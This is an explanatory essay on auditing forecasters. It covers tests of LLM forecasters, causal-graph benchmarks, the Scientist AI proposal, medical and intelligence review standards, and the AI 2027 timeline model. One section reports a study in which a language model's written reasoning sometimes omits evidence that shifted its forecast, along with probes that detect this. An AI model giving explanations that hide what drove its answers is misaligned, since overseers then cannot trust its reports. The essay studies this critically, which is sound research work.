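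An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the probability. The sign-reader's forecasts would become inaccurate after the towns installed filters, but a health officer who believed the sign-reader's claim would expect them to stay accurate. The officer could not have foreseen the change from the forecasts' years of good scores.

### Changing the evidence

A tester can check faithfulness by changing one piece of evidence and leaving the rest alone. For example, the tester gives the forecaster a file describing cloudy water and a laboratory report of contamination, then the same file with a report of clean water. If the forecaster relies on the report, the probability should fall from 0.5 to 0.1. If it stays at 0.5, the forecaster is relying on something else. The tester can also change the cloudiness, which the explanation doesn't mention, and see whether the probability changes.

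*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a July 2026 study from Goodfire and Eternis, applied tests like these to Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small language model trained for forecasting. The model reads a question and several news articles and writes out its reasoning. It then gives a short answer, such as the name of a court, and a probability that the answer is right.

The researchers took 354 questions and removed one article at a time, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They ran each version three times and averaged the stated probabilities. They measured changes in the reasoning by comparing its wording before and after each removal, allowing for how much the wording varies when the model answers the same prompt repeatedly.

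In 460 comparisons, removing the article changed the average probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance. Across all the comparisons, the rank correlation between the change in reasoning and the change in probability was only .22.

Some of the 107 cases may be noise. If the model's probabilities for one prompt have a standard deviation of 10 points, two averages of three probabilities each will differ by more than 5 points over half the time, even if nobody removes anything. The comparison of wording is also crude, since changing "likely" to "unlikely" reverses an argument but barely alters the text.

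The researchers also inserted false evidence. They used Claude Sonnet 4 to write one misleading article for each of 489 questions and to judge whether the forecaster's reasoning mentioned that article.

| Response to the false article | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Influenced, and mentioned it | 81.2% |
| Not influenced, but mentioned it | 14.7% |
| Influenced, without mentioning it | 2.5% |
| Neither | 1.6% |

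The model failed to mention the inserted article in 2.9% of the questions where that article influenced the forecast. This figure counts missing mentions, while the 23% for removed articles counts cases where the wording stayed similar, so comparing them doesn't show that the model is more honest about inserted articles. A question also counted as disclosed if any of the three answers mentioned the article.

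In four out of five cases, a false article misled the model, and the model's stated reasoning correctly identified that article as a source it had relied on.

### Reading the model's internal state

A language model computes its answer in many layers, each of which produces numbers called activations. The Goodfire and Eternis researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, to estimate from these activations whether the model's answer will turn out to be right.

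Their main probe was no better than the model's stated probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it was better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.044 against 0.093. When the model stated 93%, for example, its answers were right only 70% of the time. The calibration gap was larger for two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash (0.054 against 0.287) and GLM-4.5-Air (0.102 against 0.255).

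This comparison favours the probes, because the researchers fitted them to thousands of known outcomes and left the stated probabilities unadjusted. Recalibrating the stated probabilities on the same outcomes might have removed much of the difference. They did recalibrate in a separate test on mathematics problems, and for one of the two models the recalibrated confidence had a lower calibration error than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

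They also checked whether a probe's estimate changes when the written reasoning doesn't. The estimate moved in the same direction as the stated probability for 84% of all removed and inserted articles, and for 79% of the 107 cases where the reasoning stayed the same.

The study calls the probe a "lie detector", which is too strong, because the researchers trained it to predict right answers, not to identify reasons. A change in the probe's output shows that something inside the model changed along with the forecast, but not which evidence mattered. This is an observed association. To show that particular activations produced the forecast, someone would have to change those activations and see whether the forecast changes too.

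### Answers that come before the reasons

The researchers then tested a larger model, Eternis-Forecaster 32B, by making it answer immediately, without writing any reasoning. The immediate answer matched the answer the model gave most often after reasoning on 67% of the main test questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in two other sets. Its stated confidence was also nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of .90 on the main set.

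Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on the main set. When the model's immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and ended in the same wrong answer 72% of the time.

The study concludes that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. This shows that the model usually doesn't need the written reasoning to reach its answer, but the reasoning may still affect the answer when it is there. Someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 will give the same answer with or without working it out, but may still rely on the working when they do it. A more direct test would be to edit the reasoning partway through and see whether the answer changes to match.

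An explanation written after the decision can still be faithful, because the model may weigh an article while reading the prompt and then correctly describe what it did. But the reader can't assume that the written steps produced the probability.

### Other models and people

These results come from two fairly small models in one family, and larger systems may behave differently. A system that searches the web while reasoning can't have taken the search results into account before it started. Written reasons can also contain useful information whether or not they are faithful. For example, GPT-5.1's reasons helped Yuan and colleagues' trained model improve its forecasts, but that doesn't show that those reasons produced GPT-5.1's own probabilities.

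People's reports of their reasons are unreliable too. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking passers-by to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave the pair's position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

A person's explanation is harder to test than a model's, because a tester can't make someone forget an article and forecast again. The nearest equivalent is to show the article to a random half of a group and compare the two halves' average forecasts, much as Tversky and Kahneman mentioned the invasion of Poland to only one group in Istanbul. This measures the article's average influence, but doesn't show whether any one person's explanation is faithful. A language model can answer the same question many times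 with no memory of its earlier answers, so a tester can compare a single model's forecasts with and without the article.

### Comparing the stated causes with what happened

A faithful explanation can still name the wrong causes. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) scores the causes a forecaster gives as well as its answers. The test has 345 questions about past events, 248 from news stories and 97 from the prediction market Polymarket. The forecaster receives a simulated date and can search only articles published before it, which limits leakage.

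The forecaster gives an answer, a probability and its sources, and in some versions also draws a causal graph of dated events. After the question resolves, an AI system that knows the outcome builds its own graph from later articles and scores how strongly each event affected the result. The five highest-scoring events are the key events, and the forecaster gets credit for each one if its graph contains a similarly described event dated within seven days of it.

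Chi and colleagues tested six models on 120 of the questions, leaving out for each model any question its training data might have covered. The table gives averages over the remaining 525 combinations of model and question. A source counts as relevant if it also appears in the evidence collected afterwards.

| What the forecaster could do | Right answers | Key events found | Relevant sources |
|---|---|---|---|
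| Answer from memory | 58.7% | – | – |
| Draw a graph from memory | 56.6% | 4.9% | – |
| Search | 68.8% | – | 62.9% |
| Search and draw a graph | 64.4% | 9.8% | 58.5% |
| Search and draw a graph, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 14.4% | 68.4% |

Searching improved the models' accuracy by about 10 percentage points. When they also drew a graph, accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with search alone, and it fell for all six models.

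The paper concludes that drawing graphs helps models recover key events, but the experiment can't quite show this. A forecaster that only searches has no graph to score, so nobody knows how many key events it would have named if asked. The experiment can only compare graphs drawn with and without search, and searching doubled the number of key events found.

Forecasters that searched and drew graphs found slightly more of the key events when their answers were right (10.8%) than when they were wrong (8.0%). With five key events per question, even forecasters with right answers found only about half an event on average. The share of relevant sources differed more, at 62.6% for right answers and 48.0% for wrong ones.

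### Why a graph drawn with hindsight is an imperfect standard

A low score for key events doesn't necessarily mean that a forecaster identified the wrong causes. The simulated date is halfway through each question's forecasting period, so some key events probably hadn't happened yet. A forecaster who correctly says that an old water pipe makes an outbreak likely can't be expected to know which week the pipe will burst.

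The graphs contain errors. Human reviewers checked 492 of the events, accepting 68% and rejecting 23% for factual problems, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. They couldn't settle the remaining 9%. They didn't check every causal arrow or impact score.

The system's rules for building graphs also favour complicated explanations. Each graph must have more than ten events, at least 20 articles and a chain of at least three steps leading to the outcome. If a graph doesn't meet these requirements, the system adds intermediate causes and tries again. An outcome that depended mostly on luck, or had one simple cause, would still get an elaborate explanation.

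A graph that explains why an outbreak happened also implies what would have happened otherwise, which news articles can't confirm. If the town had stayed healthy, the system would have built a graph explaining that instead. A forecaster who gave good reasons to expect a healthy town would then have scored well, even though their reasoning was no better.

### Confidence in single causal links

Another way to test a forecaster's causal claims is to ask about each one separately. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open models on six published causal graphs, on subjects including COVID, liver disease and river health. For each ordered pair of variables, they asked the model whether the first directly causes the second and how confident it was in its answer.

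In a simple example from the paper, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test, so exposure leads to a positive test only indirectly. Models often mistook indirect links like this for direct ones, or reversed cause and effect. The table shows how often they claimed a direct link that isn't in the published graph.

| Actual relationship in the graph | Wrongly called a direct cause | Share of these errors with at least 80% confidence |
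|---|---|---|
| Indirect cause | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Direct cause in the opposite direction | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| Any other pair without the link | 28.2% | 78.4% |

Most pairs of variables have no direct link, so these error rates produce many false links. On the largest graph, which has 186 variables, only about 2% of the links that models proposed were in the published version.

The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only 45% of the time for the larger models and 36% for the smaller ones, compared with the 50% expected by chance. This may be partly because the models sometimes reported how likely a link was instead of how confident they were in their answer. A model that answered "no" with 10% confidence, for example, may have meant that the link was unlikely.

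How often a model gave the same answer to five versions of the question was a more useful signal. For the larger models, right answers had more agreement than wrong ones about 77% of the time. Kumar and colleagues report that the advantage of using agreement wasn't statistically significant, but no difference, however large, could have been significant in their test. With only six graphs, the p-value can't go below 1/32, and correcting for six comparisons raises that to 0.1875, the smallest adjusted p-value they report. The result is therefore weak evidence against using agreement.

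The published graphs aren't perfect either, since experts chose what to include, and those choices affect whether a cause is direct. If a graph left out infection, exposure would become a direct cause of a positive test. Some of the indirect errors are therefore less serious, but reversed arrows still matter, because a forecaster who thinks that positive tests cause infections will give bad advice about testing.

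### Computing the probability from the causes

A developer can build a system that calculates the probability from the stated reasons, instead of checking afterwards whether those reasons produced it. *CHAIN* partly does this.

A language model, GPT-4o-mini, first extracts links from a collection of articles. Each link has the form "*A* causes *B*", "*A* enables *B*" or "*A* prevents *B*", and a strength between 0 and 1. For a given question, the system looks for chains of up to four links that end in an event that would help decide the answer. It multiplies the strengths along each chain and gives less weight to old and distant evidence. It also drops chains that largely repeat a stronger one, so that several articles about the same event don't count as separate reasons.

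The chains on each side of the question are then combined as though they were independent. If the chains for an outbreak have scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, their combined score is

*S* = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)…

Suppose two chains, with scores of 0.5 and 0.4, point towards an outbreak, and a third, with a score of 0.2, points against it. The combined score for an outbreak is 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The system turns each side's score into odds of (1 + *S*)/(1 − *S*), which gives 5.67 for an outbreak and 1.5 against. Dividing the first by the second gives odds of 3.78, or a probability of 79%.

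The final forecast is a weighted average of this causal estimate and a language model's own probability. The causal estimate gets more weight when there are many strong chains on both sides. With the default settings, the three chains here would give it a weight of about 34%. If the language model's probability were 60%, the final forecast would be 0.34 × 79% + 0.66 × 60%, or about 66.5%.

A tester can see exactly how each chain affects the causal estimate. For example, deleting the chain with a score of 0.4 lowers the estimate from 79% to 67%. But the causal estimate gets at most 60% of the weight. The rest comes from a language model that has processed much of the same material, and its explanation may be unfaithful in the ways described above.

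*CHAIN* reports tests on 128 questions from each of eight datasets, using three older models. With DeepSeek-V3, its average Brier score on the four main datasets was 0.179, compared with 0.244 for asking the model directly and 0.212 for the best alternative. On the four other datasets, where it had no specially collected articles, it scored about 0.219. Asking the model directly and then rescaling its probabilities, which involves no causal reasoning, scored 0.228.

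These scores show that the method improves forecasts, but not that its causal links are real. A link's strength measures how well an article supports the link, not how often the cause produces the effect, so multiplying strengths doesn't give a true probability. If local newspapers blamed outbreaks on the mayor's feud, the system would add the feud to its graph and faithfully calculate a forecast from it. The tests also used ordinary forecasting questions, so they don't show whether the system's forecasts change correctly when someone intervenes on a cause.

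### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, called Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Its main purpose is safety, since it would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own, but it would also be a forecaster whose probabilities come from explicit causal theories.

The design has two parts. A "world model" proposes causal theories and works out how probable each one is given the evidence. An "inference machine" then answers questions by averaging over the theories:

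P(answer) = Σ P(theory | evidence) × P(answer | theory).

Suppose a contaminated town installs a filter that clears its water. Under the theory that cloudiness is harmless, the probability of an outbreak stays at 0.5. Under the theory that the germs live on the particles, it falls to 0.1. If the evidence makes the first theory 75% probable and the second 25%, the forecast is

0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.4.

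If a laboratory test ruled out germs on the particles, the forecast would rise to 0.5, and the reason for the change would be clear. The old record fits both theories, so a system that committed to either one would be overconfident.

The design also distinguishes whether a statement is true from whether someone would write it. An ordinary language model learns from text, so it can learn to write convincing explanations of outbreaks without learning what causes them. Scientist AI would treat a written claim as evidence with several possible causes, including that the writer was lying or mistaken.

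Scientist AI remains largely a research programme. In July 2026 the nonprofit LawZero published *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), announcing a paper by a team under Bengio. The paper, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), gives a mathematical argument that such a predictor would be safe, but nobody seems to have published a test of a complete Scientist AI's forecasts against real outcomes.

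*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that the proposal doesn't define how much of the world the theories would cover, and that the world model may have to include people's thoughts and societies. Forecasting an election or a war would require this. The interviewer Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would work as well in practice as in theory, and think it may arrive too late to matter.

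The main difficulty for forecasting is that no computer can average over every possible theory, so the inference machine would be a neural network that learns to approximate the average. Its probability could fail to match the theories that are supposed to explain it. A tester would still need to change the evidence for a theory and check that the forecast changes by the right amount.

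## How would one audit a forecaster from start to finish?

Suppose the town council wants to hire a forecaster and has two years to test the candidates. It can run the tests in an order that keeps anyone from adjusting the early steps to suit the later results.

1. Write the questions and the rules for resolving them. "Will there be an outbreak?" is too vague, so the tester might define an outbreak as 20 laboratory-confirmed cases within 30 days, set a deadline and name someone to settle disputes. The tester also decides how many questions to ask. A question fails if two people could apply its rules to the same events and get different answers.
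2. Record every forecast with its date, the stated reasons and the information the forecaster had. Without this record, people can forget bad forecasts or remember them as vaguer than they were. A forecaster fails if forecasts are missing, or if news of the outcome could have leaked to them.
3. Choose the baselines, such as the base rate in earlier years, a simple rule or a market price. A tester who chooses after seeing the scores can always find a baseline that the forecaster beats.
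4. Score the forecasts with a proper scoring rule. The forecaster fails if the score is no better than the baseline's, and the result is inconclusive if luck could explain the lead.
5. Test calibration, both overall and within groups chosen in advance. A failure is an error too big to be luck and big enough to change someone's decision.
6. Check consistency by asking related questions separately. The forecaster fails if the probabilities can't all be right.
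7. Change one piece of evidence at a time and ask again. The forecaster fails if the forecast ignores evidence that the explanation relies on, or follows evidence that the explanation leaves out.
8. Ask for forecasts under interventions, including some that should have no effect. The forecaster fails by predicting the wrong effect.
9. Retest after conditions change, for example after a new law or in a new region. The forecaster fails if the calibration or the skill disappears.

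Scoring, testing calibration and retesting need resolved outcomes. The tester can check consistency and change the evidence given to the forecaster on the first day. The tester can also ask intervention questions early, but grading the answers takes an experiment or a simulation unless the intervention's effect is already known, as with stirring harmless clay into the water.

The table shows the Brier scores that the forecasters of the 200 towns would get, with the base rate as the baseline. The retest takes place after filters are installed that clear the water but leave the germs.

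| Forecaster | Score | Calibration | Consistency | Changed evidence | Interventions | Retest after filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate | No skill (0.21) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | No skill (0.21) |
| Storyteller | Fail (0.41) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail (0.41) |
| Overconfident mechanism | Fail (0.25) | Fail | Pass | Pass | Effect twice too large | Fail (0.25) |
| Sign-reader | Pass (0.17) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail (0.25) |
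| Mechanism | Pass (0.17) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass (0.17) |

Every forecaster passes the test in which the tester changes the evidence, because each one honestly reports what they rely on. A sign-reader who falsely claimed to test for contamination would fail it.

Only an intervention can distinguish the sign-reader from the mechanism forecaster. The retest also distinguishes them because the towns intervened by installing filters. If it had followed another ordinary year instead, both forecasters would have passed again.

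The choice of intervention also matters. If the tester asks only about a plant that removes the contamination, the sign-reader will correctly say 0.1, because removing the contamination also clears the water. The mistake appears only when the tester asks about a filter that clears the water but leaves the germs.

### Two procedures in use

Medical researchers publish thousands of prediction models a year, and reviews have found that most are of poor quality. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) gives reviewers 34 questions for judging such models, 16 about their development and 18 about their evaluation. Reviewers check, for example, whether the model uses only information available at the time of the prediction, whether the people who determined the outcomes knew the predictors, whether the sample was large enough and whether test data leaked into training.

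The last question asks whether the researchers evaluated the model's performance appropriately, for example by its calibration, discrimination and net benefit. Net benefit measures how useful the forecasts are to someone who acts above a threshold *c*:

net benefit = (true alarms − false alarms × *c*/(1 − *c*)) / number of cases.

Suppose the health officer sends a clinic to every town where the forecast is above 0.2. Using the sign-reader's forecasts, the officer sends clinics to 100 towns, 50 of which have outbreaks, so the net benefit is (50 − 50 × 0.25)/200, or about 0.19. Using the base-rate forecaster's, the officer sends clinics to all 200 towns, for a net benefit of 0.125.

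None of the 34 questions is about causes. That is reasonable for a tool that assesses predictions, but doctors also use predictions to choose treatments. Moons and colleagues give the example of QR4, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease and informs decisions about drugs and lifestyle changes. A predicted risk of 20% doesn't show how much a drug would lower that risk, so doctors need a trial to estimate the reduction.

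American intelligence agencies emphasise the reasoning instead. According to the National Intelligence University, several of their estimates stated levels of confidence without explaining them, including the badly wrong October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to evaluate their analysis, and in 2007 they adopted common standards. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI).

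The directive gives each phrase a range, which fixes the problem Sherman Kent found in 1951. "Unlikely" means 20–45%, for example, and "very likely" means 80–95%. Analysts may not put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. They must also separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives, explain changes from earlier judgments and, where appropriate, name signs that would change their minds.

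The ranges lose some information. An analyst who puts the probability at 21% and one who puts it at 44% would both write "unlikely". The scale also stops at 1%, so it has no phrase for a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dam failure.

A bigger gap is that nobody has to compare the forecasts with what happened. According to the directive, clear judgments make it possible to assess accuracy later, but in the regular reviews it requires, reviewers grade each product against the standards. van Gelder (2019), in *The ODNI Rating Scale issues abound*, questions the scale they use, including its efficiency and its treatment of expertise. Karvetski and colleagues give another reason for doubt, because they found almost no correlation between people's ratings of written reasons and the accuracy of individual forecasts.

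| Step | PROBAST+AI | ICD 203 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear questions | Yes | Partly, through standard phrases and stated timing |
| Dated record | Partly, by checking what was known when | Partly, by explaining changes of judgment |
| Baselines | No | No |
| Scores and calibration | Yes | No |
| Consistency | No | Yes, within a product |
| Changed evidence | No | Partly, by saying what follows if an assumption is wrong |
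| Interventions | No | No |
| Retest | Partly, by distinguishing tests on new data | No |

The sign-reader could pass both an intelligence review and a PROBAST+AI evaluation, while a storyteller who wrote well and listed alternatives might satisfy the intelligence reviewer but would fail the PROBAST+AI evaluation once someone plotted the outcomes against the forecast probabilities.

### Near-term questions and long-range risks

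An auditor can't score forecasts about 2100 or check their calibration for many years. One substitute is to test the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried this with its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate of these groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which luck could explain. Members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

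Individual participants did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, which suits such rules. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

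Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But they all depend on the pace of AI progress, so the evidence is much weaker. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on green technology. They expected 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide to be captured from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. In these examples the experts expected faster change in both fields, which helped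 them on AI and hurt them on green technology. This may partly explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall.

Participants' accuracy on the 38 questions barely correlated with the probabilities they gave for the long-term catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute concludes that short-term accuracy gives limited evidence about whose long-term forecasts to believe. Noisy scores could also hide a real link. If skill explained only a quarter of the variation in people's scores, a true correlation of .30 between skill and beliefs about risk would appear as .15.

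Short-term questions are more informative if they test an assumption behind the long-range forecast. Someone who expects powerful AI soon because benchmark scores are rising quickly should also forecast high scores for next year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher scores. But two people can expect the same scores and disagree about what those scores mean, and benchmark results alone can't settle that disagreement. According to Epoch AI, this kind of disagreement is a crucial difference between Eli Lifland, who had a median date for human-level AI of around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who expects it to take decades.

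Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* asks companies that predict powerful AI to define it precisely and to say what they expect to happen before it arrives. Waiting for the final outcome may tell us very little about who forecast better. If one person gives a 1% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and another gives 10%, the absence of a catastrophe favours the first forecast by only 1.1 to 1 (99% against 90%).

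### Scoring forecasters against each other

A tester who can't wait for the outcome can score forecasters by how well they predict other people's answers. In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a version called peer prediction.

Suppose half of all towns have contaminated water, and two inspectors test a town independently with kits that are right 80% of the time. If the first inspector's kit shows contamination, the probability that the second's does too is

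0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

If the first inspector's kit shows clean water, the probability that the second inspector's kit shows contamination is 0.32. The tester turns the first inspector's report into the corresponding forecast, then gives it a Brier score against the second inspector's report. Lower scores are better. When the first kit shows contamination, reporting this honestly has an expected score of 0.22, and lying has one of 0.35. The first inspector therefore does better by reporting honestly, as long as the second inspector is honest.

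But both inspectors do even better by ignoring their kits and always reporting contamination. Each inspector's report then produces a 0.68 forecast that the other will report contamination, which always happens, so the score is 0.10. Some later versions remove this particular incentive by comparing answers across many questions, so that inspectors get no reward for always agreeing.

Reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses two separate groups of skilled forecasters. Each forecaster is scored on how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If the forecasters can't communicate and expect the other group to look for the truth, their own honest estimate may be their best guess at that median. The method can also be used for questions that never resolve, such as how many deaths a policy would prevent compared with doing nothing.

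Reciprocal scoring's weakness is that it doesn't penalise errors the whole group shares. Suppose a participant in 2022 believed AI had a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, but knew that superforecasters would say about 2.3%. If the score were the squared distance from the superforecasters' median, answering honestly would bring a penalty of about 0.077, and copying the group would bring none. AI did win gold, so the honest forecast was better, with a Brier score of 0.49 against 0.95 for the copied one, where lower is better.

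Two groups of sign-readers would likewise agree that filters prevent outbreaks, and both would get perfect scores. Choosing groups with different training and sources makes shared errors less likely. The tester can also mix in questions that will resolve soon, without telling forecasters which ones, so that copying the consensus carries some risk.

### A scenario with a model behind it

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story about the future with a quantitative model behind it, so an auditor can examine the model before the story's dates arrive. Published in April 2025, it describes month by month how AI might become superhuman in 2027, and it has two endings. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy and considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, accepts in a podcast interview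 (AXRP, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that extra detail makes a story less likely to come true, but he thinks working through specific hypotheses is worth it.

The model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task a company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Its simpler version relies on time horizons, which the research organisation METR measures. An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The model starts with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, and the first doubling takes about 4.5 months. Every doubling takes equally long in one type of run, while in another, which had a weight of about 45%, each takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then allows for AI speeding up AI research.

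In June 2025 a physicist attacked the model's structure under the name titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. If the first doubling takes *T* and each later one takes *d* times as long as the one before, *n* doublings take

*T*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*).

However large *n* gets, this never exceeds *T*/(1 − *d*). With *T* = 4.5 months and *d* = 0.9, the limit is 45 months, after which the time horizon is infinite. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon. The table shows how long the model would take to reach a horizon of 250 hours, about a month and a half of work, without the allowance for faster research.

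| Starting horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 206 months | 45 months |

Making the first AI 60 billion times worse delays the forecast from the accelerating version of the model by only 16 months. This test applies the changed-evidence step to a model and can be done without outcome data.

titotal made several other objections. The original model treated the 10% as certain, although the results depend heavily on it. Run backwards, the model implied that AI progress was 66% faster than in 2022, while one of its authors estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3–30%. A second, more complex version included a curve fitted to a test of AI research skills, but the code used dates that the authors had entered by hand. And METR had only 11 data points, which titotal matched with six different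 curves, if one allowed plausible excuses for ignoring some of the points. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points. The group paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a bug that had shifted the median by nine months and largely caused the model's poor fit to the past. Correcting this and other problems moved the median with Lifland's settings from August 2027 to November 2029, and lowered the estimated chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. The group also agrees that many curves fit the data, but argues that an imperfect model plus intuition is better than intuition alone.

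They defend the accelerating curve by arguing that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would, by definition, have an infinite time horizon, so growth must accelerate at some point. They also argue that a lower starting horizon should come with slower doublings, because the speed of doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. With this change, an AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would take about 16 years to double its horizon for the first time and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

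That answers the objection about nanoseconds, but it doesn't support the figure of 10%. Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be without looking at what those estimates implied for *d*. Comparing tasks of hours with tasks of weeks gave a *d* of about 0.93, and comparing weeks with years gave about 0.7. If *T* is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 64 months with the first value and after 15 months with the second. The date therefore depends mostly on *d*, which nobody can yet measure well.

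### Grading and revising *AI 2027*

The scenario included many near-term predictions, so it could be checked early. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. They raised the estimate to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, the scenario predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion.

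The grade for time horizons depends on which record the grader uses. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model that matched the scenario's dates, but only 0.66 times as fast as on the published graph, which contained an error. Dated, exact records would have prevented this ambiguity. Such records also help when others misreport a forecast, as several newspapers did according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

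The forecasts and the event they predicted both kept changing in 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses the "automated coder" milestone, when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The November update focuses instead on the "superhuman AI researcher", when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

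| Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | Median August 2027 (Lifland's settings) |
| The same model, corrected | Superhuman coder | Median November 2029 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median late 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
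| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 (all the update's authors) |

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", because they didn't know what horizon an automated coder would have and disagreements about acceleration could lead to vastly different dates. They thus conceded much of titotal's case. They added two other ways to estimate the date, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

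The November revision was based on new evidence from METR, which estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level reached five months earlier than in the original scenario. Less than three months before, a speed-up that large by November had a probability of less than 4% under even their most aggressive model. Their forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown.

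If an event happens after a model gave it a probability below 4%, that counts against the model, as a surprise would against any forecaster. This evidence is not decisive, because METR's estimate for the total speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3, and the authors might not have written about a less surprising number. The medians have moved both later and earlier, as a rational forecaster's can, but the same forecast has been revised too few times to test whether they move too much.

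If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, forecasters who gave that a high probability will deserve credit. But its arrival won't show that each doubling took 10% less time than the last. One of titotal's six curves continued the faster trend of 2024–2025 with a constant doubling time, and it also reached one of the model's thresholds for a superhuman coder in mid-2027.
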